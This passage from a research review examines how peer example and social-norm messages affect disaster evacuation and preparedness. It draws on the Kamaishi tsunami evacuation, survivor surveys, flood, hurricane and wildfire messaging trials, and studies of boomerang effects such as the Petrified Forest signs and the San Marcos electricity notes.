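About 560 to 580 children were involved, depending on the source. Across the city, Toriyabe counts 993 dead and 152 missing. Kato (2024), in *The Record, Not the Miracle, of Kamaishi Primary School*, gives a total of 1,064, which includes the missing and 106 later deaths that officials attributed to the disaster. By either count, roughly one resident in 40 died or went missing, compared with five of the city's 2,900 or so primary and junior high pupils.

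The claim that "everyone was saved" is therefore slightly overstated. Asahi Shimbun's *Tsunami drills paid off for hundreds of children* reports that four of the five had been absent or had left school early, and that the fifth disappeared after escaping the tsunami and reuniting with family. Benesse's *Reopening the School with an Eye on the Fundamentals of Education* (2011) adds that a clerk at the primary school was still missing that August.

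### Why the primary school followed

Nearly all reporters and researchers agree that people in the primary school saw the older pupils leaving, but they disagree about who then decided to leave.

The Asahi Shimbun report appears to be the earliest, since its reference number suggests a date of 23 March 2011. It says that the primary pupils saw the older ones gathering in the schoolyard and joined them. But the only person the reporters quote from the primary school is the principal, and Toriyabe writes that he was away that afternoon. Three weeks later, Sankei News wrote that the children saw the junior high pupils, remembered the schools' joint drills and decided at once to run out. By the end of May, the same newspaper was reporting, in an article that Toriyabe used for his timeline, that a teacher gave the order to leave after seeing the older pupils go. The Japanese government's account,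 *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*, from the Consulate General of Japan in Atlanta, also says that the teachers decided.

Morimoto and Tsuchiya give a third cause. Morimoto had taught at the junior high school until 2010 and drew on what its teachers and pupils told him. In his account, the primary school teachers ordered the children out because local people advised it and because they saw the older pupils. Fuka Sato, then an 11-year-old at the primary school, told the Inquirer three years later for *'Miracle of Kamaishi'* that the children saw the older pupils running and ran the same way, with teachers helping them.

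The teachers probably did give the order, since several later and more detailed accounts include it and the version in which small children decide for themselves makes a better newspaper story. The local people's advice matters more for the question of peer influence, because if someone outside was already urging the teachers to leave, they might have gone a minute or two later even if they had not seen anybody run.

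It is also unclear what seeing the older pupils run changed. Morimoto and Tsuchiya say the primary school had gone up to the third floor because its staff thought a tsunami might arrive before they could escape. If so, the staff already believed they were in danger, and the older pupils showed them there was still time to run. The consulate says the school stayed inside because the building was undamaged and outside the flood zone. In that case, the sight of the pupils running was evidence that the staff had underestimated the danger. The joint drills, which began in 2009, would have helped either way, because the younger children had practised this run.

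Some pupils at the junior high school also followed others. Fumiya Akasaka, 14, told The Japan Times that the shaking was extraordinary but he hadn't really expected a tsunami. "I saw older students running and followed them", he said. A classmate said she had thought a tsunami would come and was desperate to escape. Another wasn't sure she needed to leave, but found her feet were already moving.

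Morimoto and Tsuchiya report that neighbourhood residents left after seeing the junior high pupils go, and Japan for Sustainability's *The 'Miracle of Kamaishi'* (2013) says that many of them joined the run. Neither source gives a number. Toriyabe reports that staff at the first refuge saw the children moving on and took several elderly residents from the ground floor up to the third. The ground floor flooded, but all of them survived.

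### Being the first to leave

Toshitaka Katada, a civil engineer at Gunma University who specialised in floods, had advised Kamaishi's schools since 2004. He told Japan for Sustainability that he was shocked when children on this coast said they wouldn't evacuate after an earthquake because the adults in their families wouldn't. When the city ordered an evacuation after an earthquake off the Kuril Islands in November 2006, fewer than one in ten people left, according to Sankei News. Morimoto and his colleagues asked their pupils the next day and found that almost every family had stayed at home. The schools later set aside five to ten hours a year for tsunami lessons.

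Katada taught three principles. The first is not to trust assumptions, including hazard maps, because the maps are based on past tsunamis and the next may be larger. The second is to do everything possible in the circumstances, such as continuing uphill when a refuge looks unsafe. The third is to be the first to evacuate. Katada reasoned that people who know they should leave are still reluctant to go while nobody else is going. He told the children that if they overcame this reluctance and ran, others would follow, "and you can save their lives, too". In terms of threshold models, he was trying to produce people who would leave before anyone else did.

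In 2009 the school taught Morimoto's first-year pupils, aged 12 and 13, about the psychology of people who don't evacuate. The pupils also made a film for local families, in which a child hears a tsunami warning and begs the family to leave. The family replies that if it were really dangerous, everyone would be running. The reply illustrates how pluralistic ignorance can keep a whole neighbourhood at home.

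Katada's third principle fits an older local rule, *tsunami tendenko*, which means roughly "in a tsunami, each for themselves". Katsuya Yamori's *Revisiting the Concept of Tsunami Tendenko* quotes a definition by Fumio Yamashita, who made the phrase widely known. Yamashita wrote that people should run at once and separately, without attending even to parents, children or siblings, because this is how most lives are saved. Yamori, a social psychologist, argues that besides encouraging people to look after themselves, the rule prompts others to flee, builds trust beforehand that relatives will flee too, and eases survivors' guilt.

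Parents' trust that their children will evacuate seems to matter a great deal, because parents who aren't sure will go back to look. Morimoto and Tsuchiya describe a father who was about to drive home from work, remembered that his daughter had begged him to flee separately, and did so. Pupils had also given out cards that families could stick on the front door to show that they had evacuated and where they had gone. A fisherman who had gone home to check on his family found the card, left immediately and narrowly escaped the water.

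The rule can conflict with another lesson the pupils learnt, to help people weaker than themselves. Katada wrote in Wedge (2011) about a junior high pupil who was at home when the earthquake struck. She went to help an old woman in the house behind hers, and while she waited for the woman to get ready, an aftershock toppled a chest of drawers onto the girl, killing her.

### What survivors said made them leave

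Kamaishi's schools were unusual in how they had prepared. For a wider view, Goto, Mikami and Nakabayashi, in *Fact-Finding about the Evacuation from the Unexpectedly Large Tsunami of March 11*, surveyed about 1,350 survivors later in 2011 in Yamada, a fishing town on the same jagged coast as Kamaishi, and Ishinomaki, a larger city on flat land to the south. They asked, among other things, what had triggered people's evacuation.

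| What made people leave | Yamada (179 people) | Ishinomaki (866 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The strong and very long shaking | 54% | 29% |
| Hearing the tsunami warning | 10% | 24% |
| Seeing the tsunami coming | 11% | 11% |
| Guidance from the head of the family | 6% | 12% |
| Guidance from a community leader | 6% | 8% |
| Following neighbours who left | 3% | 7% |

Most of the rest named fire or other reasons. Only 3 and 7 per cent said they had followed their neighbours, which in Yamada is about five people. The share rises to 15 per cent in Yamada and 27 per cent in Ishinomaki if those urged to go by a relative or community leader are included. By their own account, then, more people left because someone they knew told them to than because they saw others leaving.

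Other people influenced evacuation more in Ishinomaki, where the danger was less obvious, than in Yamada. Just after the earthquake, 16 per cent of those surveyed in Ishinomaki were sure that a large tsunami would come, compared with 44 per cent in Yamada. In Ishinomaki, 15 per cent passed the warning on to neighbours before leaving, compared with 2 per cent in Yamada. The unannounced cinema evacuations were consistent with this, but the two places differ in many other ways, including how often people had taken part in drills.

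These figures may understate the influence of neighbours, because each person seems to have named only one trigger. Someone who felt the shaking, hesitated, and then left when they saw their neighbours running would probably have answered "the shaking".

### Following others into danger

The worst loss of life in Unosumai happened across the river from the schools, at the two-storey Unosumai District Disaster Prevention Centre, which the city had opened a year earlier. It stood 4.3 metres above sea level and 1.2 kilometres from the shore. Residents weren't supposed to go there first in a tsunami, but the city had let them use it for tsunami drills, and people had sheltered there during a real warning in 2010. Toriyabe reports that the city's inquiry estimated that 241 people were there on 11 March and that 207 of them died. The water rose almost to the ceiling of the upper floor.

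These people did evacuate, so calm neighbours had not held them back. The inquiry found that local association officers, volunteer firefighters and city office staff had directly or indirectly guided some of them to the centre. People who had seen their neighbours gather there in drills had good reason to think it was the right place. Finding dozens of others already inside would have reassured new arrivals, just as the crowd at the first refuge, which also flooded, would have reassured the primary pupils. Following others got both groups moving, but the children survived because the collapsed cliff and a resident's advice prompted them to move on from that refuge.

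The inquiry suspected that the first official warning, which forecast a 3-metre tsunami, was another cause, but couldn't establish how it had affected people's decisions. The forecast rose to 6 metres at 3:14 p.m., about two minutes before the tsunami arrived.

The tsunami killed more pupils and staff at Okawa primary school in Ishinomaki than at any other school. The accident committee's *Report on the Okawa Elementary School Accident* (2014) concluded that the direct causes were that the staff were too late in deciding to leave and chose a destination beside the river embankment. According to Ishinomaki City's draft *Analysis of Actions on the Day*, the children and staff had gathered in the schoolyard, where a loudspeaker announced a major tsunami warning and told people to keep away from the coast and riverbanks. The announcement didn't give the expected height of 6 metres or the arrival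 time of 3 p.m. Nearby residents and parents collecting their children gave the teachers further information.

The committee attributed what happened at Okawa to poor preparation, the staff's limited knowledge and weak public information. Some writers contrast Okawa with Kamaishi, saying that people at Okawa waited because everyone around them was waiting, and that may be part of the explanation. The school had also sheltered about ten people during the 2010 warning, which could have made it seem safe. Unlike the teachers at Unosumai, the Okawa staff did not have a neighbouring school running past on a route the two schools had practised together.

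Goto and colleagues also asked survivors in Ishinomaki what neighbours who died had been doing, and pieced together the movements of 671 of the dead. About 60 per cent had stayed at home, and another 7 per cent had reached safety and then gone back to fetch something. In Kamaishi, Yuji Sasaki, the director of a local fishing association, told the Inquirer that some parents had collected children from the first refuge and taken them home, and that those children died. If this is right, those parents reversed an evacuation that the older pupils' example had prompted.

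### Shaking, teaching and the silence of the dead

Researchers can question only survivors, but even if all the dead and missing had left because their neighbours did, this reason would still rank far behind the shaking. The survey suggests that 3 per cent of survivors in Yamada left because their neighbours did. The dead and missing made up 6.8 per cent of people in the flooded part of the town. If all of them had left for the same reason, the share for everyone would be 0.03 × 93.2 + 6.8, or about 10 per cent. The same calculation for Ishinomaki gives about 11 per cent.

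The missing testimony matters much more for people who stayed, because those who died at home can't say whether a quiet street reassured them. Among survivors who hadn't evacuated, the most common reason given was that they thought the tsunami wouldn't reach their house, and 10 to 14 per cent said they were waiting to see what happened. Goto and colleagues don't list other people staying as a reason, so the survey can't show how common that reason was.

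The shaking is the most obvious rival explanation for the evacuation at Unosumai, but it does not seem to have been enough on its own to get people out of the primary school. Everyone at both schools felt it, yet those at the primary school were still on the third floor at 3 p.m.

The years of teaching are harder to discount, because children at two other Kamaishi schools escaped without the Unosumai junior high pupils to follow. Most pupils at Kamaishi Primary School, in the city centre, had already gone home when the earthquake struck (70 per cent according to Sankei News, more than 90 according to the consulate), and both sources report that all of them survived. One boy helped his grandmother to escape. Others were in a park that was an official refuge and climbed higher when they saw the force of the water. The tsunami also hit Toni Primary School, which got its pupils to high ground.

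Yamada provides similar evidence. One coastal district there ran its own drills, including at night, and kept lists of residents who would need help. It lost 3.9 per cent of its people, while four neighbouring districts that researchers expected to face a tsunami of similar force lost between 7.7 and 9.6 per cent. The comparison covers only five districts, and the well-drilled one may have differed in other ways.

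Seeing the older pupils run probably got the primary school out of its building sooner, and because there was so little time, that may have saved hundreds of lives. But these teachers and children had practised the run and had just felt an enormous earthquake. There is little reason to expect that a running child would have had the same effect in 2006, when the earthquake was far away and children who urged their families to leave were told there was no need.

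## Experiments with messages about what other households do

Officials can tell people how many of their neighbours have prepared for a disaster. The Kennedy School Review's *What Works to Increase Disaster Preparedness?* recommended this after the hurricanes of 2017, arguing by analogy. People change how much electricity they use when they see how their bill compares with their neighbours', and some late taxpayers pay after getting a letter saying that nine in ten people paid on time. The article cited no test of such a message for disasters.

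Researchers can avoid the reflection problem by choosing at random who receives a message about what other households do. Some of these trials measure choices in a game and more measure stated intentions, but very few measure what people did.

### A flood game

Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2020), in *All by myself?*, ran an online game with 1,805 homeowners, 1,200 of them Dutch and 605 Spanish. Players imagined owning a house for 25 years with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year, or about 22 per cent overall. They had savings of 65,000 units of game money, and a flood could cost them up to 50,000. At the start, they could spend 0, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 units on measures that would reduce the damage. Spending 1,000 gave the highest average payoff. Every player received about €1 for taking part, and one player, drawn at random, won their final balance at €1 per 100 units.

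The control group saw the five options with no information about other people. A second group also saw, under each option, the percentage of players in an earlier experiment who had chosen it. A third group read that 70 per cent of respondents in previous research had chosen damage-reducing measures. The last group got no information about others but, before choosing, had to guess what share of the other players would invest, because earlier work suggested that just thinking about a norm can make people follow it. The control group answered the same question after choosing.

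None of this made a detectable difference. About three-quarters of players invested something, and the average effects were between 0.01 and 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.227, the effect of giving players flood insurance in an earlier version of the game.

The two messages with real figures went to about 300 Dutch homeowners each, because the Spanish homeowners played only the control version and the guessing version. With groups of that size, the researchers could tell a message's effect from chance only if it changed the share of people investing by at least about six percentage points. The results therefore rule out a large effect of these messages but not a small one.

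The messages probably told most players something new. On average, those who were asked guessed that 46 per cent of others would invest, and about seven in ten guessed too low. However, Mol and colleagues didn't ask players for their guess after showing them the 70 per cent figure. Players may have disbelieved it, skipped it, or accepted it without changing their choice.

The researchers considered cost as one explanation. A message about other people may change what people intend to do without changing what they spend. After such a message, customers of a retail bank planned to save more and looked up savings plans, but didn't save more. The researchers therefore offered the Spanish players a free action, a button that opened a page about flood risk. Half of these players first read that 68 per cent of homeowners had installed at least one protective measure. Only 63 people clicked, and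 players who had read the message were no more likely to click than those who hadn't. This is only weak evidence against the cost explanation, because 63 clicks were too few to detect anything but a very strong effect.

Unfamiliarity may be a better explanation. Several players wrote that they had never thought about flood protection before, and people who don't know of any norm for something may not care much what others do about it. Mol and colleagues also suggest that some players had strong risk preferences that no message would change. They cite a review of field experiments on environmental behaviour, which found that norms stated outright, for instance on a screen, had weaker effects than cues in people's surroundings.

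The design of the game probably matters as well, because it removed most of the ways in which a neighbour's behaviour could influence a household. Players knew the exact chance of a flood, so they could learn nothing about the danger from other people's choices. Nobody could see what they chose, so they had no reason to feel embarrassed. The screen listed every option and its benefits, so they didn't need others to show them what was possible. They got only a hint from strangers about which option was sensible.

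The stakes were also very low. An investment of 1,000 units cost €10 only if the player won the draw, or about half a cent on average. Still, the choices had some meaning, because people who had installed more flood protection at home tended to invest more in the game (correlation 0.20).

### What people say they would do

Lim, Liu and Atwell Seate (2022), in *Are you prepared for the next storm?*, tested a wider range of messages on 2,286 adults in six hurricane-prone US states. One experiment, with 1,159 people, was about flood insurance, and the other, with 1,127, was about water barriers for the home. Participants saw a mock Facebook post from Ready.gov, the US government's preparedness campaign, and heard a recording of it. They then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how common the action was around them, how much the people around them approved of it, and how strongly they intended to take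 it.

The researchers included or left out each of four messages at random, which gave 16 combinations. The descriptive message stated how many people in the state had already acted, such as "Over 10 million Florida residents have purchased flood insurance". Another said that all local weather forecasters agreed that people in hurricane-prone areas should act. A third said that most of the participant's neighbours thought they should. The fourth gave a reason to disapprove of people who didn't act, namely that their damaged homes could harm other homes and lower property values. The table shows how much each message alone changed the ratings compared with a post containing none of the four.

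| Message | Perceived norms, insurance | Intentions, insurance | Perceived norms, barriers | Intentions, barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many residents have done it | +0.24 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| Forecasters say people should | +0.50* | +0.75* | +0.60* | +0.40 |
| Neighbours think you should | +0.29 | +0.43 | +0.62* | +0.32 |
| Not acting harms others | +0.72* | +0.61* | +0.62* | +0.30 |

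*\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.*

The message about what others had done was the only one of the four that didn't reliably raise perceived norms in either experiment, and it didn't reliably raise intentions. The messages about forecasters and about harm to others raised both perceived norms and intentions for flood insurance. For water barriers, the other three messages raised perceived norms, but none of the four reliably raised intentions.

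The results in the table do not rule out an effect of descriptive messages. Each combination had only about 70 participants, so by a rough calculation each estimate has a margin of error of about half a point either way. The effect of the descriptive message on intentions to buy insurance could be anything from slightly negative to nearly a full point, and it can hardly be distinguished from the effect of hearing what neighbours think.

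The message may also have been hard to believe. Ten million is nearly half of Florida's population, and Lim and colleagues note that few people in American communities take such measures. They chose a raw number because an accurate percentage would have been unimpressive. Messages that report low numbers also have drawbacks.

Combining the two messages didn't work better than using either alone. On a seven-point scale, intentions to buy insurance averaged 4.72 among people who read about both the forecasters and the harm to others, compared with 4.83 for the forecasters alone, 4.88 for the harm alone and 4.66 for neither. These averages pool people who saw different versions of the remaining messages. The gains from either message alone were small, about a fifth of a point, and were measured minutes after people had read the post.

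Descriptive messages seem to affect some judgements more than others. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, Vinnell and colleagues surveyed 690 people in New Zealand about a law requiring owners to strengthen buildings at risk in earthquakes. Some read how many buildings were already being strengthened, some read that 76 per cent of people supported the law, and some read both. A control group read only about the dangers. Learning that the work was under way made people see it as more feasible and identify more with their community. Learning that others approved made them support the law more. People who read both messages showed both effects.

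This fits the idea that people can learn what is possible from what others do, which may help when a task looks too difficult. But people who think an office block can be strengthened may still not pay to strengthen one, and the survey was about a law, not the participants' own homes.

Lim and colleagues report a more favourable result from a wildfire study by Howe and colleagues (2018). Residents who were told that "many people" had prepared did more to prepare, such as discussing how road closures would affect evacuation plans, than residents who got no message. Adding that most people thought others should prepare made no further difference. Talking about road closures costs nothing, which may be why a message was enough.

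Results from studies with Japanese participants are also mixed. In two preregistered experiments, telling people how many others prepare encouraged preparation among 262 Americans, but among 329 Japanese participants the effect depended on what they already thought about preparing.

Researchers in Hiroshima Prefecture, where heavy rain has caused deadly floods and landslides, found larger effects with a different message when they asked residents what they would do in a hypothetical downpour. About 23 per cent of those who read no special message intended to go to an evacuation site, compared with about 36 per cent of those who read one of the test messages. Kitano and Otake (2022) repeated the analysis in *The Heterogenous Effects of Nudges to Promote Early Evacuation* and concluded that the earlier work had underestimated the effects by 2 to 4 percentage points.

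The Hiroshima messages told residents that their own decision to leave would affect whether others left, which is close to what Toshitaka Katada taught the schoolchildren of Kamaishi. This gives residents a new reason to go first, whereas reading that most people evacuate might lead them to wait for others. The result is therefore better evidence for appealing to people's influence on their neighbours than for telling them what their neighbours do. The downpour was also hypothetical, so the result doesn't show whether residents would leave in a real one.

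### Letters about wildfire

In *Would you like to know more?* (2021), Meldrum, Brenkert-Smith and colleagues recorded what people did after receiving a letter about wildfire risk. They worked with a wildfire organisation in western Colorado to post letters to 4,564 households, signed by the organisation's specialist and the local fire chief. Every letter gave the wildfire risk rating of the recipient's community. A third of the households, chosen at random, also received the rating of their own property, and another random third received both that rating and the average rating of their ten nearest neighbours. Each letter had a code that opened a web page about the recipient's property, so the researchers could see who visited it.

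Of the 1,531 households that learnt their neighbours' rating, 12.2 per cent visited the page, compared with 12.5 per cent of the 1,541 that received the same letter without the rating. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points lower to 2 higher. Learning the neighbours' rating therefore made little or no difference to how many households visited the page.

The average could hide opposite reactions, since some people learnt that their neighbours were safe and others that they were in danger. Where the neighbours' average was low or moderate, 28 of the 194 households that learnt this visited the page, compared with 16 of the 203 that didn't. Chance would produce a difference that large, nearly 7 percentage points, about four times in a hundred. However, the researchers merged the low and moderate groups only after seeing the results, and they had compared many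 groups, so this is tentative evidence worth testing again.

People reacted more clearly to facts about their own property. Telling owners that their home was at extreme risk raised visits from 9 to 14 per cent, while telling others that theirs was at moderate risk cut visits from 22 to 10 per cent, presumably because the message reassured them.

The letters don't test a descriptive norm alone. A rating combines eleven characteristics of a property, and only some of them, such as cleared vegetation and fire-resistant materials, are the owner's doing. A household that learns its neighbours are at low risk might conclude that they have worked to reduce their risk or that they live in a safer place. It might also feel protected by them, as participants in Dickinson and colleagues' experiment in the same region seemed to.

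Visiting a web page is also a much smaller step than cutting down trees. Before the letters, the organisation had carried out fewer than two vegetation-clearing projects a year in one town, Cedaredge. In the year afterwards, it received requests for 17. This suggests that the letters did some good, but we can't tell whether the neighbour comparison made a difference, because the researchers didn't link the requests to the different versions of the letter.

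The Stockholm School of Economics' *When climate risk hits home, people listen* describes a much larger trial in Australia, in which researchers emailed nearly 13,000 homeowners in areas prone to wildfire. Mentioning a person's suburb significantly increased attention to messages about preparedness. The effect came from the place name, which can tell people that the danger is close, and not from any information about what other residents had done.

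Messages that don't compare people with their neighbours can also fail to change behaviour. In Japan, Ozaki and Nakayachi (2015) tried to increase 108 people's sense of earthquake risk and their belief that preparing works, but neither attempt led them to prepare. A disappointing result for a norm message may therefore reflect how hard it is to get anyone to prepare by giving them something to read.

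### Energy bills, tax letters and unpublished trials

Messages about what others do have worked better for energy and tax, but the effects are modest there too. Hunt Allcott's *Social norms and energy conservation* (2011) analysed trials covering 600,000 American households, some of which received regular letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. The letters cut consumption by about 2 per cent on average, by about 6 per cent among the heaviest users, and hardly at all among the lightest.

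*The behavioralist as tax collector* (Hallsworth and colleagues, 2017) tested sentences in letters to people in Britain who were late paying their tax. The most effective one said that nine out of ten people paid on time and that the recipient was in the very small minority who hadn't. It raised the share who paid over the following weeks by about five percentage points.

Paying overdue tax and saving electricity are both easier than protecting a home from floods. Late taxpayers owe the money anyway, know how to pay it and can expect a penalty if they don't. People can save electricity by turning off a light, and the next letter shows whether it helped. A household that floodproofs its home spends a large sum once and may never find out whether it was worthwhile. *Behavioural public policy for natural disaster preparedness* (2025), a review of economic experiments, lists as an open question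 whether behavioural policies can complement financial incentives. A message about neighbours might have more effect on a household that has also been offered a grant.

Published trials probably make norm messages look more effective than they are, because trials that find an effect are more likely to be published than trials that don't. In 2022 this publication bias became the subject of a dispute about "nudges", a category that includes norm messages. Nudges change how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices.

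In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of slightly over 0.4 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the same data in a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They used statistical models that estimate how many weak results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04, with an interval that extended down to zero. They noted that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work even if the average effect is tiny. Their estimate depends on how accurately the models account for unpublished results.

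DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", which apply behavioural research for governments. The trials had about 23 million participants. The nudges raised the share of people taking the desired action by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed a large part of this gap to selective publication. Their trials covered many kinds of nudge, so the 1.4-point average is only a rough guide to the effect of a norm message.

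If 1.4 points is typical, the disaster trials were too small to detect it. The wildfire letter trial, with about 1,500 households in each group, had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3.3 points. It would have needed about 9,000 households in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent. An effect that small could still be worthwhile, because an extra sentence in a letter costs almost nothing. Adding one to 100,000 letters would lead 1,400 more households to take a first step.

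Publication bias is probably less of a problem for the disaster trials, because several of the main ones were published despite showing no effect. Mol and colleagues also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as one they had predicted.

### Why surveys find a link that messages don't

Surveys find that preparing for disasters, like evacuating, is strongly linked to what other people do. Mol and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which perceived norms influenced the purchase of flood insurance more than homeowners' own perceptions of flood risk did, and another in which people who had protected their homes tended to have friends and neighbours who had done so. Some of this could be because friends and neighbours face similar danger, but that would not explain a link among people who all face the same risk.

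Such a link appeared in the flood game, where all players had the same house and the same 1 per cent chance of flooding. Players who expected more people to invest were more likely to invest themselves, but telling players that 70 per cent had invested made no detectable difference. The most likely reason is that people judge others by themselves, so players who had decided to invest thought it the obvious choice and expected most people to make it. Their beliefs about others would then result from their decisions instead of causing them.

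Comparing the two question orders gives this some support. Players who guessed others' choices before making their own gave much the same guesses as players who had already chosen. Mol and colleagues take this to mean that people form their choice and their guess together.

The hurricane experiments show the same contrast. Each extra point on the perceived norms scale went with about one extra point on the intentions scale, and the researchers' models explained around 70 per cent of the variation in intentions. But the messages explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in perceived norms, so nearly all of the link came from differences between people that existed before the experiment. Someone who likes flood insurance may give high ratings to every question about it, including questions about the neighbours. Participants' answers also didn't distinguish between what others did and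 what others approved of, which suggests that the scale partly measured a general feeling about insurance.

If perceived norms caused intentions at that rate, the three messages that raised perceived norms about water barriers by 0.6 points should have raised intentions by about 0.55. Intentions rose by 0.3 to 0.4. Because the margins of error are half a point, this is only weak evidence that the survey association overstates the causal effect, but it is consistent with the result from the game.

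The other possibility is that neighbours do matter and the messages are a poor substitute for them. Reading about ten million Floridians, or about strangers in an earlier experiment, is very different from watching a neighbour fit flood barriers. You see the barriers every day, and the neighbour can explain what they cost and may ask when you are getting yours. The smoke and alarm experiments, in which people saw what their companions did, produced far larger effects than any of these messages.

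Both explanations are probably partly right, and more trials that change a sentence in a letter won't show how much each contributes. A better test would change what people can see. Boulder County in Colorado, for example, runs a wildfire programme that gives households a yard sign once their property meets its standards. The county could give out the signs a year earlier on some randomly chosen streets, then compare how many neighbours signed up there and on the other streets.

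## Messages that say few people prepare

In October 2022, Hiroshima Prefecture and Kyoto University's Disaster Prevention Research Institute held a public lecture on why people don't prepare for disasters even when they know they should. One of Toshio Fujimi's slides reported that 55 per cent of survey respondents had never looked at a hazard map. Officials and campaigners often use figures like this to show how serious a problem is. A listener who had never looked at a hazard map might take the figure as a reason to find one, but might also be relieved to be in the majority.

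Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, argue that anyone who complains that many people do something undesirable also tells the audience that it is common. They cite a school programme in which pupils practised refusing alcohol from classmates and came away believing that more of their peers drank than they had thought. If people copy what they believe is common, such a campaign can have a boomerang effect, moving behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

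### Theft at the Petrified Forest

Signs at Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park told visitors that thieves took 14 tons of petrified wood a year, mostly a small piece at a time. Cialdini and colleagues tested similar signs over five weekends, with 2,655 visitors. They put 20 marked pieces of wood beside each of three paths, placed one of four signs at the entrance, and counted the missing pieces two hours later.

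| Message on the sign | Pieces taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |

Visitors stole most when they read that many others had stolen. However, the difference between 7.92 and 5.00 per cent would arise by chance about one time in six. The researchers had no path without a sign, so they couldn't tell whether any of the signs increased theft compared with having no sign. They counted stolen pieces rather than thieves, so a single family could have taken all five pieces that disappeared under the most successful sign.

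There is stronger evidence that "please don't remove" worked better than "please leave", though the signs also had different pictures. The first showed a thief's hand behind a red bar, and the second showed a visitor taking a photograph.

The park kept its original message. Rangers had interviewed visitors, who said that learning about the scale of the theft would make them less likely to steal. However, people are poor judges of what influences them. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents rated other people's behaviour as the least important influence on their own, yet their beliefs about others predicted their behaviour better than any other belief in the survey. Some of that link may exist because people assume that others are like themselves, as players in the flood game seemed to.

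### Electricity in San Marcos

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) reported the best-known boomerang effect in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*. They left notes on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California, giving each household's recent electricity use, the neighbourhood average and energy-saving tips. On a randomly chosen half of the notes, they also drew a smiling face if the household had used less than average or a frowning face if it had used more.

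| Households | Number | Daily use before (kWh) | Daily use in the next week (kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low users, no face | 79 | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Low users, smiling face | 81 | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |
| High users, no face | 64 | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| High users, frowning face | 63 | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |

High users cut their consumption. Low users who got no face increased theirs by nearly 9 per cent, while those who got a smiling face barely changed theirs. The pattern was similar over the following three weeks.

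The notes without faces saved almost no electricity overall, because high users together saved about 78 kWh a day but low users used 70 kWh more. When the notes had faces, high users saved 108 kWh a day and low users used 19 kWh more, a net cut of about 4 per cent.

The study is weaker evidence of a boomerang effect than these figures suggest, because every household got a note, which left no group without one for comparison. A family that was away for part of the first fortnight would count as a low user, and would use more electricity once it came home whatever its note contained. Such families should be about equally common among low users whose notes had a smiling face and those whose notes did not, so the fairest test is to compare these two groups. In the first week, the low users without a face increased their use by 0.65 kWh more than those with one. By a rough calculation from the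 published figures, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Over the following three weeks the gap was 0.88 kWh, which chance would produce about one time in 20.

Later trials have not shown an effect of this size. In the much larger trials that Allcott analysed, the lightest users hardly changed their consumption. A 9 per cent rise like the one in San Marcos would have been easy to detect in trials that large.

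### An example with stored water

The San Marcos notes gave the average, which leads people both above and below it to move towards it. Suppose ten households on a street have stored enough water for 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 days, an average of 3. Officials send all ten a letter giving the average, and some or all of the households move a third of the way towards it.

| Who moves | Total days stored afterwards |
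|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 |
| Everyone | 30 |
| Only households above the average | 25.3 |
| Only households below the average | 34.7 |

The three best-stocked households are a combined 14 days above the average (2 + 5 + 7), and the six worst-stocked are a combined 14 days below it (3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1). If every household moves a third of the way to the average, the street loses about 4.7 days of supplies and gains about 4.7, much as happened in San Marcos when the messages had no faces. If a word of approval keeps the best-stocked households from cutting back, the street gains about 4.7 days overall.

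Campaigns often describe the typical household instead of the average. On this street five households have a day or less of water and five have two days or more, so the median is 1.5 days. If every household moves a third of the way towards 1.5, the total falls to 25 days, because the few households with a lot of water lose more than the others gain. A letter reporting that most households have very little would therefore do more harm than one giving the average.

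How the water is spread among households matters as well as the total. If everyone moves towards the average, the three households with no water each gain a day's supply, which could be worth far more to them than the ninth and tenth days are to the household that had ten. Families are unlikely to pour stored water away because a letter tells them they have more than their neighbours. They might fail to replace old bottles, but their supply would take months or years to shrink that way. Schultz and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to every kind of behaviour, since saving electricity is private and repeated, and it saves money.

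### Tests on disaster preparation

The psychologist Taku Ozaki tested this more directly in an experiment described in his doctoral thesis at Doshisha University in Japan. The 107 students who took part could get two cans of emergency biscuits by walking to another building and filling in a short questionnaire. Some read that 88.9 per cent of earlier participants had done so, and others that 11.1 per cent had. In the first group, 87 per cent went, compared with 64 per cent in the second.

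Students who saw a low figure prepared less than those who saw a high one. But every student saw one figure or the other, so the high figure may have encouraged people while the low one had no effect. The students may also have been copying others' willingness to help a researcher rather than their interest in emergency food. The figures didn't change how many cans the students said they would buy.

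Ozaki then tested whether a high figure could have a boomerang effect. He reasoned that people who dislike the idea of preparing might seize on the minority who don't follow the majority. Participants in his online experiments could open a leaflet about disasters. Some first saw a picture, which Ozaki reproduced in 2023, showing that 68.2 per cent of others had read the leaflet. It also listed reasons why the other 31.8 per cent hadn't, such as having no time or already being prepared.

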